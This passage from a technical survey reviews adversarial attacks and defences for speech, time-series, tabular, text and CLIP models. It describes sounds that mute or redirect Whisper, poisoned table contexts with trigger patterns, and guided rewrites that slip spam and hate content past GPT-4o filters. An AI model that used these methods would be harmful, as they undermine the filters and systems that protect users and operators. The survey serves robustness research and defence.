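A higher signal-to-noise ratio means a quieter perturbation. At 27 dB, the perturbation's typical amplitude is 4.5% of the speech's, and at 40 dB it is 1%. The usual score is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% if the model outputs enough extra words.

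Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, is robust to background noise, but *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) reports that white-box perturbations at 35 to 40 dB fooled it and that it resisted untargeted attacks no better than older recognisers. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes a single 0.64-second sound that imitates Whisper's internal marker for the end of a transcript. Playing this sound before a recording makes Whisper transcribe nothing. The sound works on other datasets and other speech tasks, but it is specific to Whisper. *Controlling Whisper* (2024) describes a similar sound that makes the model translate when its operator has set it to transcribe. Shen's *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) points out that most other attacks need a perturbation tailored to each recording.

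The most useful study for products is *TransferBreaker*, by Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned four public speech recognisers (two versions of Whisper, plus wav2vec2 and MMS from Meta) on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They then prepared attacks at 27 dB on the public versions and played them to the fine-tuned ones, without querying the fine-tuned models first. The attacks raised the average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6% on the fine-tuned models and from 24.5% to 136% on the public ones. The increase after fine-tuning was therefore about two thirds as large as on the public models.

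The studies of image encoders left open whether more fine-tuning would break the link. Nafez and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two of the recognisers on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech. Increasing the data from 30 to 1,000 hours reduced the error under attack by only 4 or 5 points, leaving it around 82%. They made just one pass over the data, and longer training might change the weights more. Still, the experiment doesn't support relying on private fine-tuning for protection.

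The main results don't include an attack built on an unrelated recogniser, so ordinary fragility could explain some of the 76-point rise. The muting sound works on only a narrow range of models, which suggests that model family matters in speech, but it is a different kind of attack.

The same study also tested a defence called TransferBreaker. Adversarial fine-tuning normally uses examples made against the model being trained, which reduced the error under attack to 42.8%. TransferBreaker adds examples made against the frozen public model, which is what an outsider would attack. It also penalises the recogniser when its internal representation of an altered recording differs from the public model's representation of the clean one. This reduced the error under attack to 27.8%, and the error on clean speech was 18.9%. An attacker who trained a private copy with the same method did better,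 raising the error to between 37% and 49% on Polish and Portuguese.

### Time series

Time-series foundation models make zero-shot predictions of the next values in a series, such as hourly electricity use. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six of these models on eight datasets covering energy, traffic, weather, web services, births and sales. They left all weights frozen and gave the models 128 past readings in the main tests.

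The attacker may change a share r of the readings, by default the most recent, each by at most ε times the variance of the series. With r = 0.25, the attacker can change the last 32 readings by default.

Scaling by the variance is odd because it makes the budget depend on the units. A demand series with a standard deviation of 10 megawatts has a variance of 100, so ε = 0.25 allows changes of 25 megawatts. In gigawatts, the same series has a variance of 0.0001, and the same ε allows changes of only 0.025 megawatts. The formula may have been meant to use the standard deviation, but even then the largest budget would let every reading move by a full standard deviation, which is a large change.

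The score is the increase in forecast error divided by the clean error, so a score of 1 means the error doubled. The table gives the range of scores over the eight datasets, with each score averaged over budgets with r and ε from 0.25 to 1. SimBA is an attack that only queries the model.

| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.6 to 48.8 | 1.0 to 4.0 |
| Moirai | 0.3 to 1.6 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
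| UniTS | 0.1 to 1.5 | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| TimeMoE | 0.0 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Chronos | not run | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| TabPFN-TS | not run | 0.5 to 2.5 |

Google's TimesFM was among the most accurate models on clean data but by far the least accurate under PGD. On the electricity data, its average error rose from 27% of actual demand to more than seven times actual demand, which is large enough that a simple plausibility check would catch it.

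The PGD attack on TimeMoE evidently failed, since SimBA did more damage on all eight datasets. TimeMoE sends each input through only some of its parts, which probably masks the gradient that PGD relies on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that the model's design may contribute to its apparent robustness to PGD. Chronos and TabPFN-TS turn readings into discrete categories, so the study has no PGD result for them and their true worst case is unknown. UniTS held up best against query-based attacks, which the researchers attribute to its training on several tasks, though they ran no experiment to isolate that effect.

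Targeted attacks are harder to notice. The attacker multiplies the model's own forecast by a number or adds a steady drift to it, then searches for a perturbation that makes the model produce the altered forecast. The score is the share of the distance to this target that the attack covers. When the target was a reversed forecast (multiplied by −1), PGD covered 58% of the distance on TimesFM, 48% on Moirai, 45% on UniTS and 23% on TimeMoE. If every point moved by the same share, the TimesFM forecast would become −0.16 times the original, which is nearly flat and only slightly reversed, and the other three forecasts would not reverse. These figures are averages over all budgets, and the study shows individual forecasts that the attack did reverse.

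Attempts to change the forecast's amplitude worked better on TimesFM, where the attack moved the forecast 70% of the way to half its original amplitude and 62% of the way to double. On UniTS, attempts to halve the forecast moved it further from the target. Attempts to change only one stretch of the forecast also mostly failed.

A longer history improves a model's forecasts on clean data but gives an attacker more readings to alter. When the attacker could change half the readings, lengthening the history from 128 to 512 readings raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold. Forecasts were most sensitive to changes in the readings just before the forecast period.

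*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points to a weakness in most attacks of this kind, which alter each input window independently. A deployed forecaster runs repeatedly on overlapping windows. If the attacker changes the reading for three o'clock, the next run normally receives the same false value, so an attack that needs a different value for each run may be impossible to carry out.

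Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested no fine-tuned models, so it remains an assumption that such models inherit the vulnerability. This matters little for products that use the frozen model, because the tested model is already their core. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), for example, proposes using TimesFM, without training it on an industrial plant's data, as a second detector for attacks that get past the plant's first one. TimesFM's vulnerability to altered readings is a reason to test that detector against an intruder who knows about it.

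### Tables

TabPFN and TabICL were trained on large numbers of synthetic tables. A developer supplies labelled rows, called the context, along with a new row, and the model predicts the new row's label without changing any weights. This is zero-shot in the sense that the model is not trained for the task, although the context contains examples of it.

An attacker can't change the columns of a table as freely as the pixels of an image. A loan applicant can misstate their income but can't edit a credit bureau's record, and the monthly instalment has to agree with the loan amount and interest rate. A realistic perturbation budget therefore combines a maximum distance with rules about which altered rows are possible.

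Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked TabPFNv2 and TabICL under such rules. Their method first runs a version of PGD that penalises broken rules and repairs the row after each step, then a genetic search, which combines and mutates candidate rows. They report recall, the share of truly positive rows that the model still labels positive:

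| Model | Credit, clean → attacked | Phishing links | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, is the usual choice for such data, and STG is a specialised neural network. Djilani and colleagues conclude that the foundation models are more vulnerable than the best specialised ones, which is true when they are compared with STG. But TabPFNv2 kept 15%, 26% and 44% of its recall on the three datasets and XGBoost kept 15%, 17% and 44%, so a team that switches from XGBoost to TabPFNv2 loses little robustness. The genetic search was essential to the test, because TabICL would have scored 82.9% on phishing links with the gradient steps alone.

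A product built on TabPFN combines public weights with a private context. Djilani and colleagues tested whether an attacker can manage without that context, and they also transferred attacks from seven conventional models. These are the recall figures for TabPFNv2:

| Attack prepared on | Credit | Phishing links | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.6 | 97.0 | 70.5 |
| TabPFNv2 with the product's context | 9.2 | 25.4 | 30.8 |
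| TabPFNv2 with a tenth of that context | 46.0 | 62.2 | 36.9 |
| TabPFNv2 with other rows from the same source | 32.6 | not possible | 35.4 |
| The most damaging conventional model | 9.9 | 62.5 | 50.4 |

Keeping the context private helped on credit and phishing data but hardly at all on intensive-care data. Using the same foundation model as the product clearly helped the attacker only on the intensive-care data. On credit data, attacks built on an unrelated network did as much damage as direct attacks on the product. The comparison is imperfect because the conventional models were probably trained on far more of the original data than an outsider would have.

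Random noise is another useful control. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on records of network traffic. They set a budget for how much each column could change, measured in standard deviations. On one dataset with a budget of 0.05, their attack changed TabICL's answer 35 percentage points more often than random noise did. At 0.5, the difference was under one point. All three models were vulnerable at some budgets. However, the attack could change every column, and Nassiri and colleagues caution that some altered records may not represent traffic that could exist.

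They also attacked the context itself by doctoring ten of its 2,000 rows, giving each a particular pattern and the label "benign". The models then accepted most malicious traffic carrying that pattern. On one dataset, TabPFN-2.5 accepted 96% of it and TabICL over 99%. XGBoost accepted none, but only because its training data contained no doctored rows, so this result is not evidence that it is safer.

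Two studies report more favourable results. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) found TabPFN stable when its tables contained irrelevant columns and mislabelled rows. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN's average accuracy stayed above XGBoost's under eight manipulations, falling from 85.4% to 75.6% at its lowest. The manipulations included distorting columns and adding misleading rows to the context, but unlike the stronger attacks, they didn't search for the most damaging version of each individual row.

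Changing the context can also harden the model. Djilani and colleagues replaced context rows with adversarial versions that kept their correct labels. TabPFNv2's recall under attack rose from 9.0% to 41.2% on credit data and from 25.2% to 69.4% on phishing links, with little change on clean rows. Adversarially fine-tuning the weights helped much less. When they built the new context using only the attack's gradient steps, recall on credit data under the full attack reached just 14.7%.

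### Text

Changing a single character can reverse a text's meaning, as when "now" becomes "not". Limiting how many characters or words an attacker may change therefore does not limit how much the meaning changes. Some tests instead let the attacker rewrite the text freely and use a language model to check whether the meaning is the same, so the limit on the attack is only as reliable as that model's judgment.

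AdvGLUE (2021) is an early collection of altered inputs for standard language tasks. PromptRobust (2023) alters the developer's instructions, from single characters up to whole sentences, and reports the share of performance lost. Such tests are more useful to a developer choosing how to word instructions than to someone assessing the risk of attack, because an attacker can usually change only the input.

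*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as zero-shot filters for spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. An older attack, which adds typos, swaps synonyms or paraphrases without guidance, fooled them in at most 1.2% of cases. A guided attack, which uses language models to explain the filter's decision and rewrite the text accordingly, succeeded against GPT-4o in 47% to 97% of cases, depending on the dataset. A minimum similarity score from a language model limited how much the text could change.

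In some of these successful attacks, the filter may have been right to pass the message, because a rewrite can score as similar to a hateful original without being hateful itself. Sultana and colleagues found that a simpler version of their attack often left only fragments of the original, and that Llama still rated these fragments as highly similar to it.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, took more care over this. Their target, Jev, is a commercial language model that answers questions about a text with a probability, an option or a level instead of prose. They attacked only questions that Jev answered correctly, and had language models discard every edit that changed the right answer. That removed 31% of the synonym edits. They then sent the surviving texts to eight open models of the same type:

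| Edit | Jev's correct answers overturned | Open models, same texts |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 24.1% | 6.7% to 12.7% |
| Synonyms | 9.1% | 3.2% to 10.4% |
| Paraphrase of one segment | 8.0% | 5.3% to 13.6% |

Resending the same request overturned 0.17% of Jev's answers. A single attempt per question, without search, overturned 0.8% of answers across the three kinds of edit combined, close to the rate for the blind edits against GPT-4o. The character attack needed a median of 578 queries.

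These losses are far smaller than those of image encoders, but the attacks are also weaker because both studies only queried their targets. A white-box attack on an open model might cause much larger losses.

*Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) tests newer models on a different kind of change. GPT-4o disguised mathematics problems at three levels of difficulty, the hardest of which presents the problem as a software bug report. GPT-5 still recognised the type of problem in 98%, 98% and 64% of cases, and the smaller GPT-5-Nano in 93%, 64% and 34%. Small classifiers trained on top of Qwen3, an open language model, lost much of their accuracy, while methods that use Qwen3 without training a classifier kept some accuracy on the two easier levels. So a classifier that a developer adds to a model can itself be a weak point. The disguised problems were not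 optimised to fool a particular model, so the test measures how models handle difficult inputs more than how they withstand attack.

None of these studies develops an attack on a public language model and then tries it on a product fine-tuned from that model. Hu, Zhang and colleagues came closest by testing the same altered texts on one open model before and after an extra stage of reinforcement learning. The texts overturned 7.7% of the model's correct answers before the extra training and 7.5% after. The training didn't remove the weakness, but the texts came from attacks on Jev, so the result doesn't show that the weakness passed from one version to the next.

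### How the four compare

The losses in this table use different scores and budgets, so they don't rank the four kinds of model.

| Input | Budget | Measured loss | Evidence that products inherit the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB | Word error of fine-tuned models up from 16.4% to 92.6% | Tested and found, even after 1,000 hours of fine-tuning, but without an unrelated model as a control |
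| Time series | Share of readings changed, and a limit on each | Error up to 50 times as high for TimesFM, and at most about 2.6 times for Moirai, UniTS and TimeMoE | Shown only for use of the frozen model, and assumed after fine-tuning |
| Tables | Distance, plus rules about possible rows | TabPFNv2 keeps 15% to 44% of its recall | Tested with a private context, and clear on one dataset of three |
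| Text | Number of edits, or a similarity score | Small edits overturn 8% to 24% of Jev's correct answers, and guided rewrites fool GPT-4o in 47% to 97% of cases | Not tested from a public model to its fine-tuned versions |

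## Training a more robust image encoder

One defence against attacks on CLIP is to train its image encoder further until small changes to the pixels no longer move an image's embedding far. Nearly all of these methods use adversarial training, and most of the research on them is about CLIP.

### A search inside an update

Adversarial training nests one problem inside another:

min over weights θ of Σ_i [ max over z with ‖z − x_i‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, z, y_i) ]

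Here x_i is a training picture, y_i its label, z an altered version of x_i within the budget, and L the loss. For each batch, the training program holds the weights fixed and runs a few steps of PGD to find altered versions with a high loss. It then holds those versions fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. The next batch needs new attacks because the updated encoder has different weak points. The text encoder stays frozen, so class names keep their embeddings.

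The inner search slows training because each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. With ten steps per picture, training takes about eleven times as long. PGD also finds only an approximately worst input, so training this way doesn't prove that the encoder is robust.

The methods differ mainly in their choice of L, which determines what the encoder must still get right when someone alters the picture.

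### TeCoA trains against class names

*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* introduced TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. Its loss is

−log [ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y)) / τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_k)) / τ) ]

where φ and ψ are the image and text encoders, t_k is the sentence for class k, and t_y is the sentence for the right class. This is half of CLIP's original loss, with a fixed list of class sentences in place of captions. In the toy example from the first section, with τ = 1, the loss is 0.57 for the clean picture and 0.87 for the attacked one. Training would adjust the encoder to lower the 0.87.

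Mao and colleagues used this loss for fine-tuning and for visual prompt tuning, which keeps the weights fixed and learns extra values that the model adds to every picture or inserts among its patch vectors. Fine-tuning worked better than prompt tuning with the text-guided loss but worse without it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the comparison using TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, for training. Under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255, average accuracy over 16 datasets was 17.4% for unmodified CLIP, 18.3% for TeCoA with prompts and 27.0% for TeCoA with fine-tuning. Prompts also cut clean accuracy from 60.0% to 28.5%, while fine-tuning cut it to 47.0%, so prompts are a poor choice with this loss. The gain from fine-tuning was less than a third of the 31-point average gain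 Mao and colleagues reported, perhaps because the training set was small.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses in TeCoA's loss. In the toy example, the loss is lowest when every cat picture has the embedding (1, 0), exactly in line with the text "cat". A product might need to distinguish two breeds with text embeddings (0.97, 0.24) and (0.97, −0.24). The original embedding (0.9, 0.2) has a cosine similarity of 1.00 with the first breed and 0.90 with the second. After training moves it to (1, 0), both similarities are 0.97 and the product can't tell the breeds apart. The loss also ignores the embedding's length. An encoder that outputs (9, 2) instead of (0.9, 0.2) has the same loss, but a product that uses raw embeddings would get an input ten times as large as it expects.

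### FARE keeps embeddings where they were

Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses no class names or labels. Its loss is

max over z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_org(x)‖²

where φ_org is a frozen copy of the original encoder. The new encoder must give every altered picture the embedding that the original gave the clean one. The clean picture is itself one of the permitted versions, so its embedding must stay in place too. In the toy example, the attack causes a loss of 0.32. FARE also penalises both of the changes that TeCoA overlooks, with a loss of 0.05 for (1, 0) and about 69 for (9, 2).

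A theorem links this loss to classification. For any picture x and any text t,

| cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ_org(x), ψ(t)) | ≤ 2 ‖φ(x) − φ_org(x)‖ / ‖φ_org(x)‖

and the same holds with the new embedding's length in the denominator, so the smaller of the two bounds applies. The proof first shows that the similarity to a text can't change by more than the distance between the two image embeddings after scaling both to length 1. It then bounds that distance with the triangle inequality.

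The guarantee covers every text, including class names not considered during training. The same proof works if the new embedding comes from an attacked picture. An answer is guaranteed to stay the same if the top class's original lead exceeds twice the bound, because the top class can lose similarity while its rival gains it. In the toy example, "cat" leads "dog" by 0.76, so the answer is safe if the embedding moves less than 0.175. Changing the answer would actually take a movement of 0.49, so the theorem is conservative here.

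The theorem doesn't bound how far an attack can move the embedding of a new picture. Training keeps that distance small on ImageNet pictures under PGD, but only testing can show whether it stays small for other pictures or attacks. FARE copies the original encoder's mistakes along with its correct answers.

### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Schlarmann and colleagues used both methods to train CLIP's ViT-L/14 on ImageNet with the same settings, once with a training budget of 2/255 and once with 4/255. The table shows average accuracy over 13 zero-shot datasets. The last column is the clean accuracy lost divided by the accuracy gained under attack at 4/255.

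| Encoder, training budget | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Clean points lost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 0.49 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 0.30 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 0.59 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 0.37 |

At 4/255, TeCoA and FARE give almost the same protection, but TeCoA loses 18.9 points of clean accuracy and FARE loses 12.0. Even the better encoder misclassifies about two thirds of attacked images.

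Increasing FARE's training budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowers clean accuracy by 5.9 points. It raises accuracy by 11.9 points under the larger attack but by only 2.8 points under the smaller one. A team that expects only very small changes to its images therefore has little reason to train at the larger budget.

Training settings alone can shift the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. In a trial on a smaller encoder, a tenfold higher learning rate lowered FARE's zero-shot clean accuracy from 48.6% to 44.4% and raised its accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 21.9% to 23.8%. A gap of a few points between two studies of the same method may therefore come from their training settings.

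### What the averages hide

The cost varies enormously between datasets. These are some of the individual results for the encoders trained at 4/255, with attacks at the same budget:

| Dataset | CLIP, clean | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, attacked | FARE, clean | FARE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (used in training) | 74.9% | 75.2% | 44.3% | 70.4% | 33.3% |
| STL-10 (ten broad classes) | 99.3% | 93.4% | 74.3% | 96.0% | 74.4% |
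| Car models | 77.9% | 37.9% | 8.4% | 63.8% | 12.7% |
| Aircraft types | 31.8% | 11.8% | 2.1% | 22.0% | 2.6% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6% | 22.5% | 6.6% | 18.3% | 11.1% |
| PCAM (tissue slides) | 52.0% | 50.0% | 44.0% | 50.0% | 50.2% |

On ImageNet, the training dataset, TeCoA loses no accuracy on clean images and scores 11 points higher than FARE under attack. Someone who tested only on ImageNet would therefore choose TeCoA and miss that it loses half of CLIP's accuracy at identifying car models.

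EuroSAT has ten classes, so a model that always gives the same answer scores about 10%. FARE lowers accuracy from 62.6% to 18.3% even without an attack, and accuracy under attack is 11.1%, about the same as guessing. This encoder is useless for a product that reads satellite images. Satellite images look very different from ImageNet photographs, and Nern and colleagues' hardened encoder also lost its robustness on unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

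FARE leads TeCoA by half a point in average accuracy under attack at 4/255, but most of that lead comes from PCAM, a two-class dataset on which FARE's 50% accuracy is no better than chance. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA. FARE's real advantage is its higher accuracy on clean images.

### Guidance from the original model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues' method, PMG-AFT (pre-trained model guided adversarial fine-tuning), keeps TeCoA's loss and adds two terms:

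L = L_TeCoA + α · KL( P_adv ‖ P_orig ) + β · KL( P_adv ‖ P_clean )

Each P is a list of class probabilities, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one list is from another. The encoder in training gives P_adv for the attacked picture and P_clean for the clean one, while the original CLIP gives P_orig for the attacked picture. The second term therefore keeps the new encoder's predictions close to CLIP's, and the third keeps its predictions on attacked pictures close to those on clean ones.

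In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' tests at 1/255, adding the second term to TeCoA mainly improved clean accuracy, which rose from 47.0% to 58.3%, while accuracy under attack rose only from 27.0% to 28.4%. Adding the third term then raised accuracy under attack to 32.0% but lowered clean accuracy to 55.7%.

These robust scores are much too high because the test used ten-step PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, PMG-AFT's average fell to 17.9% and TeCoA's to 10.3%, which still left PMG-AFT ahead.

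PMG-AFT compares probabilities over the training classes, and FARE compares whole embeddings. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) analyses what each comparison leaves out. FARE penalises movement of the embedding equally in all directions, whether or not the direction affects the meaning. Comparing probabilities protects the differences between class texts, but weights each pair of classes by the product of their probabilities. If CLIP gives a picture 98% for "cat" and 1% each for "dog" and "truck", the weight is 0.0098 for cat and dog but 0.0001 for dog and truck, so the difference between dogs and trucks has almost no protection.

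The method in that study, TRAG, asks the text encoder which directions matter. Before training, it makes small changes to the numbers that represent the words of each ImageNet class name and records how the text embedding moves. It assumes that these movements correspond to possible changes in meaning. The penalty for moving an image embedding by Δr is then

Δrᵀ M_x Δr

where the matrix M_x gives more weight to directions in which the texts most relevant to picture x move easily. All the matrices have the same total weight. In two dimensions, equal weights of 1 and 1 penalise a movement of 0.1 by 0.01 in either direction. Weights of 0.4 and 1.6 penalise it by 0.004 in one direction and 0.016 in the other.

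The study tested seven methods the same way. The researchers trained CLIP's ViT-B/32 on ImageNet at 2/255 and attacked it at 2/255 with AutoAttack's two APGD attacks, with 20 steps each. The averages below leave out ImageNet, because a score on the training dataset isn't zero-shot. Besides the methods already described, the table includes QT-AFT, which uses captions; AGFT, which replaces the labels with CLIP's own softened probabilities; and TGA-ZSR, which keeps the encoder's attention on the parts of the image that match the text.

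| Method | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Training time, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.8% | 0.4% | |
| TeCoA | 48.8% | 26.5% | 4.1 |
| TGA-ZSR | 51.4% | 28.7% | 7.4 |
| PMG-AFT | 53.6% | 32.0% | 6.2 |
| FARE | 57.1% | 29.7% | 3.0 |
| QT-AFT | 56.1% | 30.2% | 3.3 |
| AGFT | 56.1% | 33.7% | 4.6 |
| TRAG | 58.8% | 34.7% | 4.1 |

TRAG comes first in both columns, but each method kept its own training settings, so the table compares whole recipes. A separate trial under one recipe better shows what TRAG's matrix adds. With ImageNet included, TRAG scored 59.6% on clean pictures and 35.1% under attack. Replacing its matrix with equal weights in all directions, as in FARE, gave 58.7% and 34.4%. FARE itself scored 57.1% and 29.3%. About nine tenths of TRAG's advantage over FARE under attack therefore comes from the rest of the recipe, which adds TeCoA's label-based loss to the penalty on movement.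 A team could get most of the benefit by combining the FARE and TeCoA losses.

The same study also trained and tested encoders at matching budgets. These averages include ImageNet:

| Budget | TeCoA, clean / attacked | FARE, clean / attacked | TRAG, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 56.3% / 38.4% | 61.9% / 38.7% | 63.7% / 44.4% |
| 2/255 | 49.2% / 26.3% | 57.1% / 29.3% | 59.6% / 35.1% |
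| 3/255 | 42.9% / 18.9% | 52.5% / 22.8% | 56.4% / 28.1% |
| 4/255 | 37.5% / 14.0% | 47.7% / 17.9% | 54.6% / 22.2% |

Unmodified CLIP scores 65.6% on clean images. At 4/255, TRAG lowers that score by 11 points, FARE by 18 and TeCoA by 28. Newer methods have reduced this loss of accuracy more than they have improved protection against attacks.

Similar training works on SigLIP. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, the unmodified encoder ranked the right caption first for 88.3% of clean images but only 1.0% after a white-box PGD attack at 2/255. This is evidence that SigLIP has the usual weakness to altered pixels. For a version hardened with TRAG, the figures were 84.2% and 62.1%.

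### Captions and web pictures as training data

An ImageNet label may identify the dog in a picture but leaves out the grass, the ball and the leash. QT-AFT, the method in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), addresses this by using a multimodal language model to write a detailed description of each training picture. It combines these descriptions with a penalty on changes to the embedding, as in FARE.

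The captions add little to zero-shot classification. In the comparison above, QT-AFT scores half a point higher than FARE under attack and one point lower on clean pictures. The captions help more when the task involves sentences. With CLIP's ViT-B/16 trained on captioned web pictures, QT-AFT found the right Flickr30k photograph for a caption 44.8% of the time under attack and 64.5% of the time on clean pictures, compared with 39.3% and 61.6% for FARE.

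Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, dropped ImageNet altogether. Their method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes CLIP on a million captioned pictures from the web with CLIP's original loss. The attack alters all the pictures in a batch together so that they match each other's captions, and the encoder learns to match them correctly again. These are average results over 14 datasets at 1/255:

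| Method | Clean | AutoAttack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 33.9% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with guidance from the original CLIP | 55.8% | 37.7% |

The gain from web data alone is modest. Under PGD attack, AdvFLYP is less accurate than PMG-AFT on ImageNet (31.2% versus 39.4%) and only slightly more accurate on artistic renditions of the same classes (42.5% versus 41.0%). Some of the robustness that ImageNet-trained encoders show on ImageNet evidently doesn't carry over to other kinds of pictures.

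None of these encoders offers much protection against perturbations larger than those it was trained on. The best AdvFLYP version that Xing and colleagues trained at 1/255 kept only 4.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

Tests by Xing and colleagues also contradict the TRAG study on two methods. In their tests, TGA-ZSR scored 37.9% under PGD at 1/255 but 0.07% under AutoAttack, while the TRAG study measured 37.7% at the same budget using two of AutoAttack's attacks. FARE scored 21.0% in their tests and 38.7% in the TRAG study. The datasets differ slightly, but not enough to explain these gaps. Xing and colleagues trained with two-step attacks, whereas FARE's original recipe uses ten steps, which may account for its lower score. TGA-ZSR's drop under AutoAttack looks like gradient masking, though an error in either test is also possible. A buyer should therefore test the specific weights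 on offer, whatever method the seller used.

### Changing only the first layers

In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a hardened encoder that makes it robust. They replaced the layers of ordinary CLIP with those of a FARE encoder one at a time, starting from the input. Most of the robustness appeared after the first two replacements, while replacing the later layers lowered clean accuracy on a dataset of flowers.

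They also compared the first attention layer's output for a plain white picture with its outputs for 500 random ones. This layer combines information from different patches. In the FARE encoder, the outputs were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP. The layer's output in FARE thus hardly depends on the picture, and later layers use information that bypasses it. FARE's input layer also responds less to fine detail, where many adversarial changes lie.

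R-Adapt imitates both effects without changing CLIP's weights. It blurs the image slightly and either mixes the first attention layer's output with a fixed set of values or replaces the output with them. These values can come from a white image, which requires no training, or from training on 2,000 attacked ImageNet images.

The reported results are extraordinary, but the attack used to measure robustness seems to have been far too weak against every hardened model in the test. Over 16 datasets, the trained version scored 67.0% on clean pictures, less than three points below CLIP, and 57.2% under one of AutoAttack's attacks at a budget of 4/255. FARE lost just 3.4 points under that attack, compared with 28.7 in Schlarmann and colleagues' test at the same budget. TeCoA's accuracy under PGD was 48.7% at 1/255 and 48.4% at 4/255, although the larger budget should do much more damage. For the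 version without training, PGD lowered accuracy to 39.2%, while AutoAttack's supposedly stronger attack left it at 48.4%.

Adversarial images made to attack ordinary CLIP would produce such a pattern, because hardened encoders barely react to them. A fault in the attack would also produce it. Whatever the cause, Nie and colleagues' scores can't establish that R-Adapt is more robust than FARE. An attacker who has the weights can compute gradients through the blur and the fixed values as easily as through any other layer. The finding about where clean accuracy is lost doesn't depend on attacks, and may be more useful than the defence itself.

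### Hardening from the start

Fine-tuning takes an encoder already trained on 400 million captioned pictures and trains it further against attacks on about a million pictures. *Double Visual Defense* instead uses attacks throughout the main training of the image encoder. AdvXL, a 2024 project, had already trained image classifiers this way on web-scale data.

The resulting encoder, ΔCLIP, learned from DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion captioned web pictures. Its loss is CLIP's own loss on attacked pictures. To save computing time, the researchers did most of the training on small pictures with weak attacks:

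| Stage | Picture width | PGD steps | Budget | Pictures processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 pixels | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 pixels | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 pixels | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

They then compared ΔCLIP with the published FARE and TeCoA encoders on the same 1,000 pictures per dataset, using the two 100-step APGD attacks. These are the results at 4/255, with the average taken over nine datasets outside the ImageNet family:

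| Dataset | CLIP, clean | FARE, clean / attacked | ΔCLIP, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5% | 70.8% / 35.4% | 74.8% / 60.0% |
| Car models | 77.9% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 91.7% / 88.0% |
| Aircraft types | 31.6% | 22.0% / 2.4% | 40.3% / 30.4% |
| EuroSAT | 62.6% | 18.2% / 11.1% | 37.8% / 5.0% |
| Average of nine | 72.7% | 56.6% / 23.8% | 73.0% / 56.3% |

ΔCLIP matches ordinary CLIP's average clean accuracy and more than doubles FARE's accuracy under attack. No fine-tuning method comes close to it on the narrow classes, such as car models, where earlier hardened encoders failed.

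The comparison isn't a fair test of the training method, though, because ΔCLIP is also a larger network (ViT-H/14), takes larger pictures and was trained on different data. OpenCLIP, an ordinary encoder trained on LAION, scores 89.6% on clean car pictures, almost 12 points more than OpenAI's model of the same size, so training data alone can explain much of ΔCLIP's lead there. The right baseline would be an ordinary ViT-H/14 trained on DataComp-1B, which would probably beat ΔCLIP on clean pictures. Hardening therefore still reduces accuracy, but a bigger model and more data can make up for the loss.

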